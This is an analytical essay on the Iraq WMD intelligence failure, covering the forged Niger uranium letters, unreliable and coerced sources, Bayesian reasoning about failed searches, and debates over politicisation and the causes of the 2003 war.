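On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome copies of letters that purported to show a deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The State Department passed them to CIA officers, who neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters, because the papers had come through State Department channels. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, warned that the letters might be fakes. WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, obtained copies only months later, and the CIA kept answering officials' questions about the deal without mentioning INR's doubts or testing the letters.

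The United States gave the letters to the IAEA in February 2003, and the inspectors recognised them as forgeries almost at once. They found bad letterheads, forged signatures, misspellings and wrong titles for officials. The document describing the agreement cited an out-of-date law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A minister who had resigned 11 years earlier was listed as a signatory. The IAEA also compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and questioned Zahawie.

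The director of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. Four days later the CIA accepted this in *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), and in early April it recalled the three Italian reports.

### Did Britain have separate evidence?

The British dossier of September 2002 also claimed that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and Bush cited the British claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. Butler's committee defended both statements as "well-founded". It argued that Iraqi officials had visited Niger, that several sources said the visit was to acquire uranium, and that Britain had never claimed Iraq actually bought any. Britain also had separate intelligence about Iraqi enquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The committee thought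 the forged letters did not undermine Britain's assessment, because Britain did not have them at the time.

The political blog Talking Points Memo disputes this last point, saying that the more important of Britain's two reports on Niger was Italy's written summary of the same forged letters. If so, that report was no more reliable than the forgeries, even though British analysts had not seen the originals. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the British government has not published the underlying intelligence.

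Norman Dombey, a physicist at the University of Sussex, objected that France controlled Niger's uranium mines and that Iraq already had about 550 tonnes of uranium compounds. However, the IAEA was monitoring that stock, so a secret programme would have needed another supply. Dombey argued more convincingly that enrichment is the difficult part of making a bomb, and that a request for ore would be weak evidence that Iraq could enrich uranium.

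The evidence against the British claim is also incomplete. Zahawie said he had gone to Niger to invite its president to Baghdad. Excerpts from his travel report supported him, but the Iraqi government had supplied those excerpts. The IAEA concluded only that it had no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. In June 2003 the CIA told Tenet that, without the forged letters, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

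### A false claim under coercion

Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi had run a training camp for jihadists in Afghanistan. After his capture, the CIA sent him to Egypt for interrogation, where he falsely claimed that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. He withdrew the claim after the invasion and said he had invented it to stop his interrogators from abusing him. DIA analysts had suspected early on that he was misleading them, partly because he gave so few details, but Powell used his claim too.

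A coerced prisoner has a reason to say whatever his interrogators want to hear, and he can learn what that is from their questions. If his answers match what the agencies already believe, he may have taken them from the questions.

### Why false reports looked like good evidence

Janabi wanted asylum or Saddam's removal, the INC wanted the regime overthrown, whoever sold the letters probably wanted money, and al-Libi wanted the abuse to end. None of these motives depended on whether Iraq had weapons. A system that rewarded informants for reporting hidden AI training would give people a similar reason to make false reports.

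Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that some refugee would convincingly describe the mobile laboratories if they existed, and a 10 per cent chance that one would make them up if they did not. The story has a likelihood ratio of 3, so an analyst who had thought it 20 per cent likely that the laboratories existed should raise that to 43 per cent. A hundred reports from the same man would add little unless they contained details that a liar would probably get wrong. A second refugee who independently told the same story would raise the figure to 69 per cent, but it should stay at 43 if he had only heard the first man's story or been coached to repeat it.

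Germany shared Curveball's information with both the United States and Britain, so the two governments' similar conclusions about mobile laboratories were largely based on one man's account. Circular reporting hid this from the people reading the assessments. In September 2002 British analysts thought a new informant had provided some corroboration. He had described mobile fermentation equipment for making single-cell protein, used in food and animal feed. He was suspicious of its purpose but did not connect it with biological weapons.

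Secrecy made such errors harder to catch. On 11 September 2002 MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, issued a report from "a new source on trial" that Iraq had accelerated production of chemical and biological agents, and restricted it to a few senior readers. Brian Jones, who headed the technical branch for such weapons in Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, objected that the draft dossier was too certain about chemical production. His managers told him that the report, which he could not see, justified the wording. MI6 withdrew the report in July 2003, after its supposed original source denied supplying the information.

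Butler's committee also heard that MI6 had weakened its checks in the mid-1990s, when it moved the officers who tested reports into the teams that ran the sources. Team leaders needed to produce intelligence, and the officers checking it were often junior. The head of MI6 defended the merger but admitted that the service had lacked experienced staff for one of the Iraqi cases. The committee noticed that two main sources who still seemed reliable after the war had given less worrying accounts of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons than the sources whose reports had come into doubt.

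### Tests that would have exposed the errors

Some of the best tests needed no new spies or technology. The table shows when someone could first have carried out each test.

| Claim | Test | When it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball's laboratories | Compare his description of the trailers' route with satellite pictures, which showed a wall across it | By 2001; two foreign services pointed out the wall, but analysts suggested it was temporary |
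| Curveball's laboratories | Question him directly about the contradictions | The BND refused until 2004 |
| Curveball's career | Check his employment and travel records | Probably only after the invasion, since the main witnesses were in Iraq |
| The Niger deal | Check the letters' dates, laws and officials | From 9 October 2002 |
| Harith's report | Check whether the source had a fabrication notice | From May 2002 |
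| Al-Libi's claim | Ask for details that others could verify, without coercion | From his capture |

The CIA could not force Germany to produce Curveball, but the Robb-Silberman commission thought its leaders should have pushed harder, even if that considerably strained relations with the BND. They could also have refused to rely so heavily on a source they could not question. Detecting the forgery in the Niger letters would have taken much less effort. An analyst could have checked a calendar four months before the IAEA saw the letters and found that a date given as a Wednesday fell on a different day.

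Exposing these sources would have removed most of the evidence for the newest and most alarming claims, though it would not have proved that Iraq had no weapons. McLaughlin's assistant told the commission that without Curveball, the biological assessment had one other human source "but not much more". That evidence would have supported the agencies' earlier judgement that Iraq could have biological weapons, but not their new judgement that it had them.

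## Why did finding nothing not change the agencies' minds?

In the seven years before the invasion, nobody found a stock of chemical or biological weapons in Iraq, or a plant that was making them. Most American analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding them well. Intelligence officers call hiding activities and misleading observers *denial and deception*. Iraq had fooled the agencies before, and over time they came to treat its concealment as a fact that needed no separate evidence.

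### The lessons of 1991 and 1995

In 1991 analysts learned how much of Iraq's nuclear effort they had missed, and from then on they expected Iraq to hide whatever it rebuilt. In 1994 the agencies' joint committee on nuclear intelligence judged that Iraq had not yet restarted its programme but was "determined to covertly reconstitute" it, according to *Case Study*.

UN inspectors were less suspicious for a while. In June 1995, UNSCOM still did not believe Iraq's account of its biological work, but it reported that Iraq had disposed of the essential parts of its missile and chemical programmes and that the remaining gaps did not look like an effort to hide banned weapons (*'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, 1995).

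Anyone who had trusted Iraq in June looked naive two months later, when Hussein Kamel, the head of the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq then took inspectors to a farm that supposedly belonged to his family. According to the IAEA, the inspectors saw more than a hundred trunks and boxes there, with documents on every category of banned weapon.

The CIA revised its view of the episode in a 2006 internal review, *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained. PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012) quotes the review's finding that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate". Iraq had begun to tell mostly the truth just when its earlier lies were most obvious, and analysts had not spent enough time considering that it might have changed.

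### From hypothesis to presumption

In 1997 the nuclear committee had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme. It thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb. Six years had passed since the Gulf War, so the committee could not tell whether that period was already over or still to come. In 1998 some informants reported low-level theoretical research, while others said all nuclear work had stopped. In 1999, after the inspectors had left, the committee still had no specific evidence but noted that Iraq had more opportunity.

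Each of these statements was defensible, but together they allowed the agencies to estimate that Iraq was closer to a bomb just because time had passed. Kenneth Pollack, who worked on President Bill Clinton's National Security Council, recalled in an essay published by Brookings (2016) that the agencies had convinced the administration that Saddam had revived his programmes after 1998 and was only years from a nuclear weapon. The agencies' written assessment of December 2000 was less firm.

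The Robb-Silberman commission blamed analysts for letting a reasonable hypothesis, that Iraq had weapons, "[harden] into a presumption" and then demanding evidence that it did *not* have them. Iraq could hardly have met that demand because it had destroyed the weapons in secret. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, told Middle East Quarterly that he had no conclusive evidence about some of the chemical agents that Iraq said it had destroyed.

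The way the CIA organised its work may have strengthened the presumption. In September 1991 it created a Nonproliferation Center, WINPAC's predecessor, and staffed it with weapons specialists. The journalist Gareth Porter argues that these specialists tended to assume guilt and to infer a country's intentions from its technical abilities. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) writes in *Why Intelligence Fails* that weapons specialists also supervised most of the estimates on Iraq, while experts on the country played a smaller part, but he doubts that the country experts would have found the right answer.

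### How much silence should count

Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, said that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". That is true only of a search that could not have found anything. Let *d* be the chance that a search would have exposed a programme if there was one. If searches never produce false evidence, then finding nothing has this likelihood ratio:

**likelihood ratio = 1 − *d***

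An unsuccessful search cuts the odds of a programme to a tenth of their previous value if *d* is 90 per cent, and leaves them unchanged if *d* is zero.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst is 80 per cent sure that a country has a secret programme and thinks that, if it exists, it is equally likely to be badly or well hidden. Inspectors search suspicious sites and find nothing. Their search would certainly have found a badly hidden programme but could not have found a well-hidden one. Intelligence officers then question the country's scientists, which has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a well-hidden programme, and learn nothing.

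| Possibility | At the start | After the site search | After the questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly hidden programme | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-hidden programme | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| No programme | 20% | 33% | 50% |

After the site search, the analyst should think that any programme must be well hidden, but should also be less sure that one exists. The overall chance of a programme falls from 80 to 67 per cent, and the questioning then lowers it to 50.

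If the analyst believes that nothing could expose a well-hidden programme, her estimate will never fall below 67 per cent. If she assumes from the start that any programme would be perfectly hidden, the estimate will stay at 80 per cent however many searches fail. It can then only rise, for example after a suspicious purchase or a report from a new informant.

American analysts mistakenly treated failed searches as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. In a memo on biological weapons plants, which Jervis quotes, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches" by UNSCOM "indicate they are well hidden". The agencies saw Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt, but when Saddam agreed to readmit inspectors in autumn 2002, they judged that he did so partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons. They also dismissed the true explanation of the aluminium tubes as a cover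 story. Given Iraq's past, concealment was a reasonable hypothesis, but analysts needed evidence for it, such as catching Iraq in a recent deception.

The value of *d* also changed over time. While UNSCOM was working in Iraq, it had a fair chance of discovering a large programme, so its failure to find one should have counted for a lot. After it left in 1998, the lack of evidence meant less. The agencies had good reason to become more uncertain, but not more confident that Iraq had weapons.

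Even without inspectors, the lack of certain reports was some evidence against an active weapons programme. The CIA made a major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world and found little evidence of weapons work. Nobody had reported the safety measures one would expect around mobile laboratories that made biological agents. The Robb-Silberman commission points out that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons, so most scientists could not have confirmed that Iraq had disarmed. But an active programme would have needed many engineers, guards and drivers, and some of them would probably have talked. Analysts could have argued that the scientists were lying or that a separate network was doing the work, but they should have made that argument openly.

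The agencies also collected information in a way that hid the absence of evidence. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons programmes, which encouraged sources to supply some. When British intelligence heard about a new German weapon during the Second World War, it avoided this mistake by asking its agents questions that did not reveal what it suspected. CIA officers were also unlikely to report that a well-placed source had seen nothing. When the Senate committee later asked for such reports, the agencies had no simple way to find them.

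### What Hussein Kamel said

The agencies had one important witness who said the weapons were gone. On 22 August 1995 Kamel talked to Ekeus and two other UN officials in Amman for about three hours. According to the record of the meeting, UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995), he said that "nothing remained" of the biological weapons and that he had ordered all the chemical weapons destroyed.

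Kamel revealed that Iraq had kept two Russian missile launchers, nuclear blueprints on microfiche, and plans for missiles. He said the launchers were "the first step to return to production". These admissions made his other claims more credible, because someone protecting the regime would not have revealed what it had kept. He also said he would work against Saddam's government, and he could have done that better by exaggerating its weapons.

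The agencies had reasons to treat Kamel's testimony with caution. He first said that Iraq had destroyed the weapons after inspections began, then that it had done so before the inspectors arrived. He denied that Iraq had started a crash nuclear programme in 1990, although its government had just admitted it. One of the UN officials told him that inspectors had found no traces of the destruction. He also could not know what Iraq did after he left, so he could not rule out new production after 1998. But his testimony was directly relevant to leftover weapons, and the agencies had based their lower figure for the chemical stockpile on gaps in Iraq's accounts of that old material.

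Democracy Now! recounts that Bush and Powell cited Kamel in speeches about the Iraqi threat but did not mention that he had said the weapons were gone. When Newsweek reported his statement in February 2003, a CIA spokesman called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later a Cambridge analyst obtained the full record, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* (2003). Newsweek reported that the inspectors had kept Kamel's statement secret, hoping to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. That would explain the secrecy in 1995, but Jervis could not explain why the agencies paid so little attention to the testimony later.

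Brookings' *Uncertainty and WMD* argues that Iraqi denials deserved little weight, because Iraqis ran no special risk by saying their country had no weapons. That is a good reason to discount officials who repeated the government's position, but not a defector who was exposing the government's other secrets.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it had weapons

Jervis explains Iraq's behaviour using the Iraq Survey Group's report and a study of Saddam's regime by Woods and colleagues. They concluded that Saddam wanted to persuade the UN that he had no WMD, so that it would lift sanctions, but also wanted Iran and his enemies at home to believe he might still have some. Kamel's testimony offers some support for this. When the UN officials asked him why Iraq had at first kept some of its missiles and chemical weapons, he said that "our main worry was Iran".

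But the bluff was at best half-hearted, since Iraq publicly denied having such weapons. In June 1995 Saddam told members of his own party that Iraq had none, according to the summary of a recording in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with Ba'ath Party Members* (1995). Jervis accepts that Saddam was bluffing but finds it hard to understand why he gave it such priority, because Iran was not eager for another war. Saddam's wish to deter Iran was probably only part of the explanation.

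Iraq also had more mundane reasons for secrecy. Saddam feared that unlimited inspections would help the United States locate and kill him. His officials resisted private interviews with scientists because they saw any private meeting with foreigners as a security threat. Iraq withheld records of its chemical attacks on Iran because it feared lawsuits. Its scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of his reaction. All of this made Iraq appear to be hiding weapons, when in some cases it was hiding other things.

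Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like obstruction. In his UN speech, Powell presented an intercepted conversation as evidence that Iraq was obstructing inspectors. In it, one Iraqi commander ordered another to remove references to "nerve agents". According to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, a Pentagon study later concluded that Iraq was trying to clear away remnants of its old programmes. Iraq would have had reason to give such an order whether it was hiding weapons or trying to show that it had none.

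Saddam also misjudged the United States. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that it would not attack, because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. He sent offers of better relations through diplomats and journalists, and a former CIA officer said the Iraqis "really thought they could cut a deal", according to The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam*. He also overestimated how good the CIA was at spying. If he assumed the CIA knew he had no weapons, he would have seen less need to prove it.

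### Groupthink, plausibility and poor checking

The Senate committee blamed *groupthink*, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. Jervis objects that there was no such group. Many analysts worked in relative isolation, others worked in large groups with changing members, and the agencies argued fiercely about the tubes and drones. The committee used the word loosely, to mean that everyone shared an assumption and nobody challenged it. That was true, since no agency suggested that Iraq might have ended its programmes, but it doesn't explain how the consensus arose.

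Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had active programmes. This suggests that American office politics did not create the belief. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the belief was reasonable, because several services relied on the same inspectors' reports and some relied on Curveball.

Jervis thinks the agencies were wrong mainly because their conclusion was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons and hidden earlier programmes. He had money and skilled scientists, and no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. Analysts interpreted ambiguous reports with this in mind, and Jervis notes that they would rightly have read the same reports about Canada very differently. In Bayesian terms, they started with high prior odds. Jervis faults them for not realising, or telling policymakers, that their confidence came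 largely from Iraq's past rather than from new evidence.

Jervis argues that better methods would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. In his view, they should still have judged that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stockpile. He compares the evidence to a case that would win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. The Robb-Silberman commission was more critical, concluding that the agencies "could and should have come much closer" to the truth. But it did not expect them to discover that Iraq had disarmed, and it thought doubts would have remained even if they had recruited one of Saddam's confidants.

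The agencies' earlier assessments are a good test of the two views. In December 2000 analysts knew the same history and had the same suspicions, but their judgements on nuclear and biological weapons were far more cautious. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the agencies still agreed in early 2002 that they had no direct evidence of any remaining chemical or biological weapons, though Iraq might have kept some. Saddam's past was no more incriminating by October, so plausibility alone cannot explain why the agencies became so much more certain.

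Jervis acknowledges that the tubes and Curveball explain much of the change in the agencies' judgements, and better checking would have weakened both as evidence. The agencies could therefore have come much closer to the truth about nuclear and biological weapons by keeping to their earlier judgements. Jervis has a stronger case on chemical weapons, since the agencies already believed Iraq had a stockpile. He is also right that they could not have justified declaring Iraq free of weapons.

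In the last months before the war, inspectors were back in Iraq and finding no weapons programmes. This should have counted for more than the lack of evidence from the previous four years, when they were away, yet neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates. Poor checking and plausibility do not fully explain this. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, suggests that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers realised that war was coming whatever they wrote, and stopped examining the evidence seriously. He presents this as a conjecture, but at least one exchange fits it. When an officer questioned the use of Curveball's claims in Powell's speech, his superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say".

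## Did the intelligence error cause the war?

The intelligence error probably wasn't why the Bush administration wanted to remove Saddam, but it made an invasion much easier to defend in Congress and was nearly indispensable to defending one in Britain. People who argue about this often confuse three questions: whether officials pressured analysts to exaggerate, whether officials exaggerated what the analysts wrote, and whether accurate intelligence would have prevented the invasion.

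### Did officials press the analysts?

The Robb-Silberman commission's finding that no analyst gave in to political pressure rests largely on what the analysts told it. In *Case Study* the commission also quotes a former head of INR, who said policymakers "never once applied any pressure" for a particular answer. His account carries some weight because INR dissented on the nuclear programme and would have been an obvious target for pressure. In the letter to Bush that opens its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission said the agencies had reported what they believed and "were simply wrong".

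Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments of the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, thinks the inquiries asked the wrong question. He says in *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, the transcript of a public discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, that they asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms and naturally heard that nobody had. In his view, the influence was indirect. Officials' repeated questions drew analysts towards some subjects and away from others, and drafts that suited the policy got through review more easily. According to the Sun Journal, he said analysts felt "a strong wind consistently blowing in one direction".

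The commission had noticed much of this itself. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, told it that managers rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus. The intelligence officer for the region described a "zeitgeist" in which analysts increasingly thought war inevitable. The commission accepted that this climate made analysts too willing to believe dubious reports, but it blamed ordinary bureaucratic conformity. As evidence, it cited an April 2004 staff survey in which about 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical directorate.

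That survey came 18 months after the October estimate, so it is weak evidence about the mood in 2002. It also came after WINPAC had forced out the analyst who doubted Curveball and another who wanted to correct the record on chemical weapons. A former WINPAC analyst said managers worried about how a retreat from Curveball would look to the CIA's leadership and "downtown". *You Can't Handle the Truth* (Cirincione, 2005) particularly criticises the commission for labelling this bad management, since "downtown" meant the White House. The episode suggests that managers had political worries after the invasion, but it cannot show that the same worries shaped the estimate.

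The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicisation as "the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences" in *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview with his university, SMU. In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he writes that analysts were candid about how little they knew until mid-2002, when pressure from above began to remove the doubts. Cirincione similarly argues that poor methods alone cannot explain the change, because the same managers, using the same methods, had produced more cautious estimates from 1998 to 2001.

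But the evidence had changed too. The tubes, Curveball's reports and the first suspicious trucks had reached analysts by the spring of 2002, before the summer when Rovner thinks the pressure began. WINPAC's view of Iraq's biological weapons had hardened in the autumn of 2001. His argument is stronger for changes that no new evidence can explain, such as the increase in the upper estimate of the chemical stockpile, which analysts based on Iraq's old holdings.

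Rovner also cites Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's European division chief, who spent months trying to reach Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri. French intelligence had recruited Sabri, who reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile laboratories. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters about this, an official there reportedly replied that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change." If the account is accurate, at least one CIA official thought contrary evidence no longer mattered.

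Pillar himself gives the best reason to doubt that pressure produced the error. Asked what the agencies would have written without that pressure, he said he suspected that their judgements on weapons would have been fundamentally the same, with slightly different wording and emphasis. But he called the alleged alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda "a manufactured issue" and said that no assessment by the agencies supported it.

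### Did officials overstate what the analysts wrote?

The Robb-Silberman commission could not investigate this, and Cirincione points out that it did not question the president or the vice-president. The table lists three well-known statements with the intelligence behind them.

| Statement | Intelligence behind it |
|---|---|
| Cheney, 26 August 2002: there is "no doubt" that Saddam has WMD | The agencies' last thorough joint assessment, from December 2000, held that Iraq *could* have biological weapons and had taken no major steps towards a revived nuclear programme. A CIA paper of 1 August was far more alarming about the tubes |
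| Blair's dossier, 24 September 2002: Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes | One chain of reporting, later in doubt. Analysts took it to concern battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not specify them |
| Powell, 5 February 2003: "solid sources" support every statement | Curveball, a defector whom the DIA had already declared a fabricator, and al-Libi, as well as sounder material |

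Cheney had the weakest excuse, because he claimed certainty five weeks before the agencies issued a joint estimate that came close to supporting him. After October 2002, officials could repeat the estimate faithfully and still mislead the public. In June 2008, the Senate committee published the later phase of its inquiry, which compared officials' statements with the intelligence. It found that the intelligence broadly supported most claims about Iraq's weapons, although officials had left out the disagreements about the nuclear programme. The intelligence did not support claims that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

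The agencies also helped to remove their own caveats. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs, for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, although no classified estimate yet existed for it to summarise. When the Senate requested one in September, the council worked on both papers in parallel, then tried to make them match. According to *Case Study*, phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the key judgements in the process. Rovner adds that the published version played down the agencies' disagreements and came with colour photographs. The public therefore read guesses as facts in a paper that carried the CIA's authority. The commission attributed the changes to muddled drafting, while Rovner attributes them to politicisation.

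British officials were more deliberate about presentation. Rovner quotes messages in which Daniel Pruce, of the prime minister's communications staff, suggested issuing the dossier in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) because that would interest the media. Pruce also wanted to advertise that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence. When Blair presented the dossier to Parliament, he called the intelligence picture "extensive, detailed, and authoritative", although the JIC had warned that it was limited. The messages show that Blair's staff knew about the gaps and tried to make readers trust the claims anyway, but not that anyone thought the claims were false. This fits Chilcot's later criticism of the government's unjustified certainty.

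Powell is a different case. He spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech, and *Case Study* records that nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. A former CIA officer, in FPRI's *Paul Pillar on Iraq* (2006), recalls that Powell had Tenet sit behind him at the UN to show that he relied on the agencies' work. Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. Most of the agencies held that view, but the Energy Department's centrifuge experts did not.

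### Had Bush already decided?

On one account, the estimate came too late to cause the war. Bush had adopted regime change as his aim by the end of 2001, according to the Iraq Inquiry. On 23 July 2002 the head of MI6, just back from Washington, told Blair and his senior advisers in Downing Street that military action was "now seen as inevitable" and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to leaked minutes of the meeting. The estimate appeared ten weeks later, and only because senators asked for it.

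The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) quotes at length from an article by Pillar that gives more support. He says no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war. Many governments believed that Iraq had weapons and still preferred inspections and sanctions. According to the October estimate, an Iraqi bomb was several years away, and an Iraqi WMD attack on America was improbable as long as Saddam's hold on power was secure. Pillar concludes that flawed intelligence "was not what led to the war", and that the administration's real aim was to shake up the Middle East and spread more liberal politics there.

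These facts make it very unlikely that the October estimate persuaded Bush to invade. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a mistaken belief in the weapons persuaded him, because that belief was much older than the estimate. Other governments that shared the belief did not go to war, so it was not sufficient for war, but it may still have been necessary. The Downing Street minutes are evidence that the participants sincerely believed in the weapons, since they discussed what would happen if Saddam used WMD on the first day of an invasion. The minutes' phrase "fixed around the policy" is one British official's impression of Washington, and could mean anything from selective use of intelligence to falsification.

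### Uncertainty as the cause

*Known Unknowns*, by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), offers an explanation for the war that requires no intelligence error. If a state could only build a powerful new weapon in the open, a rival could keep the peace by threatening to attack before the weapon was finished. But if the state can hide its work, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before the rival can respond. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

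A much simpler model than theirs shows the logic. Let *C* be the cost of a preventive war to the attacker, *L* the loss it would suffer if its rival got the weapon, and *p* the chance that the rival has a hidden programme. If a war would certainly stop the programme, attacking is worthwhile when:

***p* > *C* / *L***

If attacks were certain, no state would risk starting a programme and attacking would be pointless, but if nobody ever attacked, every state that wanted the weapon would build it. The two sides therefore settle where *p* equals *C*/*L*. If a war costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, *p* is 20 per cent, and four out of five attacks hit a state that has no programme. If the war costs half as much, nine out of ten do. Debs and Monteiro's full model similarly implies that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that is not arming.

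*What Caused the Iraq War* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) applies this theory to the invasion. The theory fits the American expectation of a quick and easy victory, and it explains why a powerful state might attack because of a suspicion. It fits the spring of 2003 less well. Inspectors were back in Iraq and reducing the uncertainty, so a government that mainly feared the unknown had good reason to give them more time. A defender of the theory can reply that inspections could only establish what Iraq had in 2003, not whether Saddam would rearm once sanctions ended.

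### Would another president have invaded?

Frank Harvey, another political scientist, argues in *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011) that Al Gore would also have gone to war if he had won the 2000 election. Elizabeth Saunders, introducing a debate about the book, says it emphasises structural factors that would have been the same under Bush or Gore. A review on the publisher's page names two of these factors, America's unrivalled power and the effects of the 11 September attacks. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2012), Harvey notes that even Richard Ned Lebow, whose review he was answering, had at first scoffed at the claim about Gore.

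If Harvey is right, the intelligence failure matters more than Pillar allows. Democrats and Republicans both believed that Iraq had weapons, so that belief is a natural part of any explanation that does not depend on who was president. Bill Clinton shared the belief and did not invade, but he left office before the September 2001 attacks, so we cannot tell from his restraint whether the attacks or the change of president made the difference. No later president faced the same choice, so the argument about Gore remains a thought experiment.

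### Fear, power and a demand Iraq could not meet

The historian Melvyn Leffler gives the September 11 attacks the central role in his account of the war, *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), which draws on archives and interviews with officials. According to a review on the history site Bunk, he argues that American officials thought the Iraqi problem was getting worse before the attacks but felt little urgency. Afterwards they feared that Iraq's weapons could reach terrorists. Bush threatened war to make Saddam disarm verifiably, decided that the threat had failed, and invaded. Leffler summarises the causes as "fear, power, and hubris". War on the Rocks explains "power" as confidence in American military strength, which the rapid defeat of the Taliban had increased, and "hubris" as the belief that a representative government could quickly replace Saddam's.

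On this account, the intelligence error undermined the negotiations. A threat of war works only if the target can comply. Iraq could not hand over weapons it did not have, and American officials who were sure the weapons existed took its denials for defiance. A false accusation can therefore make coercion fail even when the accuser would have accepted a peaceful outcome.

Leffler disagrees with Pillar about when the decision became firm. He argues on the US Army War College's podcast War Room (2024) that the administration was not set on invasion from the start and that its fears were genuine. Bush's decision to go to the UN and accept new inspections supports him. But the Downing Street minutes also show British ministers hoping that an ultimatum on inspections would help justify a war legally, so Bush could have gone to the UN even if he had already decided to invade. The best test would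 have been Bush's response if inspectors had declared Iraq disarmed, but they made no such declaration before the invasion.

The White House ordered a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002 but never asked for a classified estimate. A leader who was undecided about the threat would have wanted the classified estimate at least as much as the public paper. This counts against any account in which careful study of the intelligence led to the decision to go to war. It counts less against Leffler's account, because he does not think Bush's fear of Iraq depended on such study. *A Roundtable on Melvyn P. Leffler, Confronting Saddam Hussein* (McCoy, Citino and colleagues, 2024) describes his account as one in which assumptions and fears drove Bush, rather than verifiable intelligence.

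Whether accurate intelligence would have prevented the war therefore depends on what "accurate" means. Certain knowledge that Iraq had nothing would have removed the main fear and probably prevented the war, but nobody expects that the agencies could have obtained it. At best they could have reported that Iraq might have some weapons and that the evidence was poor. An administration that feared the mere possibility and expected an easy war would probably still have wanted to invade.

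### Making the war politically possible

The intelligence error had more effect on political support for the war than on the administration's desire for it. Congress authorised force within a week of the release of the public version of the intelligence estimate, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Senator Bob Graham, who voted against, called the public version a "vivid and terrifying case for war", as Rovner records. To defeat the measure, 28 senators would have had to change sides. A more honest estimate might not have persuaded that many so soon after September 2001, but it would have given doubters an official document to cite.

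Pillar thinks the administration used more than weapons to sell the war. He says it stressed Iraq's supposed link with al-Qaeda in order to "hitch the Iraq expedition to the 'war on terror'", which the public cared about most. Officials could still have made that argument if the intelligence about weapons had been correct, and they made it even though the agencies doubted the link.

The British government's case for war depended much more on the weapons. Its legal argument was that Iraq had failed to meet the UN's disarmament demands, and regime change alone would not have been a lawful basis for war. The House of Commons approved military action by 412 votes to 149 on 18 March 2003, despite a large rebellion in Blair's own party. Blair said in 2009 that he would still have thought it right to remove Saddam without the weapons, but would have had to use different arguments. Those arguments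 probably would not have both won enough support in his party and satisfied his lawyers. Still, the United States had the forces to invade without Britain, so a British refusal would have left it with less allied support but might not have stopped the war.

### What the war cost

Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in 2023 that direct violence had killed about 280,000 to 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion. Estimates that include indirect deaths, such as those from damaged health care, are much less certain. Hagopian and colleagues (2013) used a household survey to estimate about 405,000 excess deaths up to mid-2011, with a range from 48,000 to 751,000. Nearly 4,500 American and 179 British service members died. The Brown project estimated the American budgetary cost of the wars in Iraq and Syria at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion with veterans' care up to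 2050.

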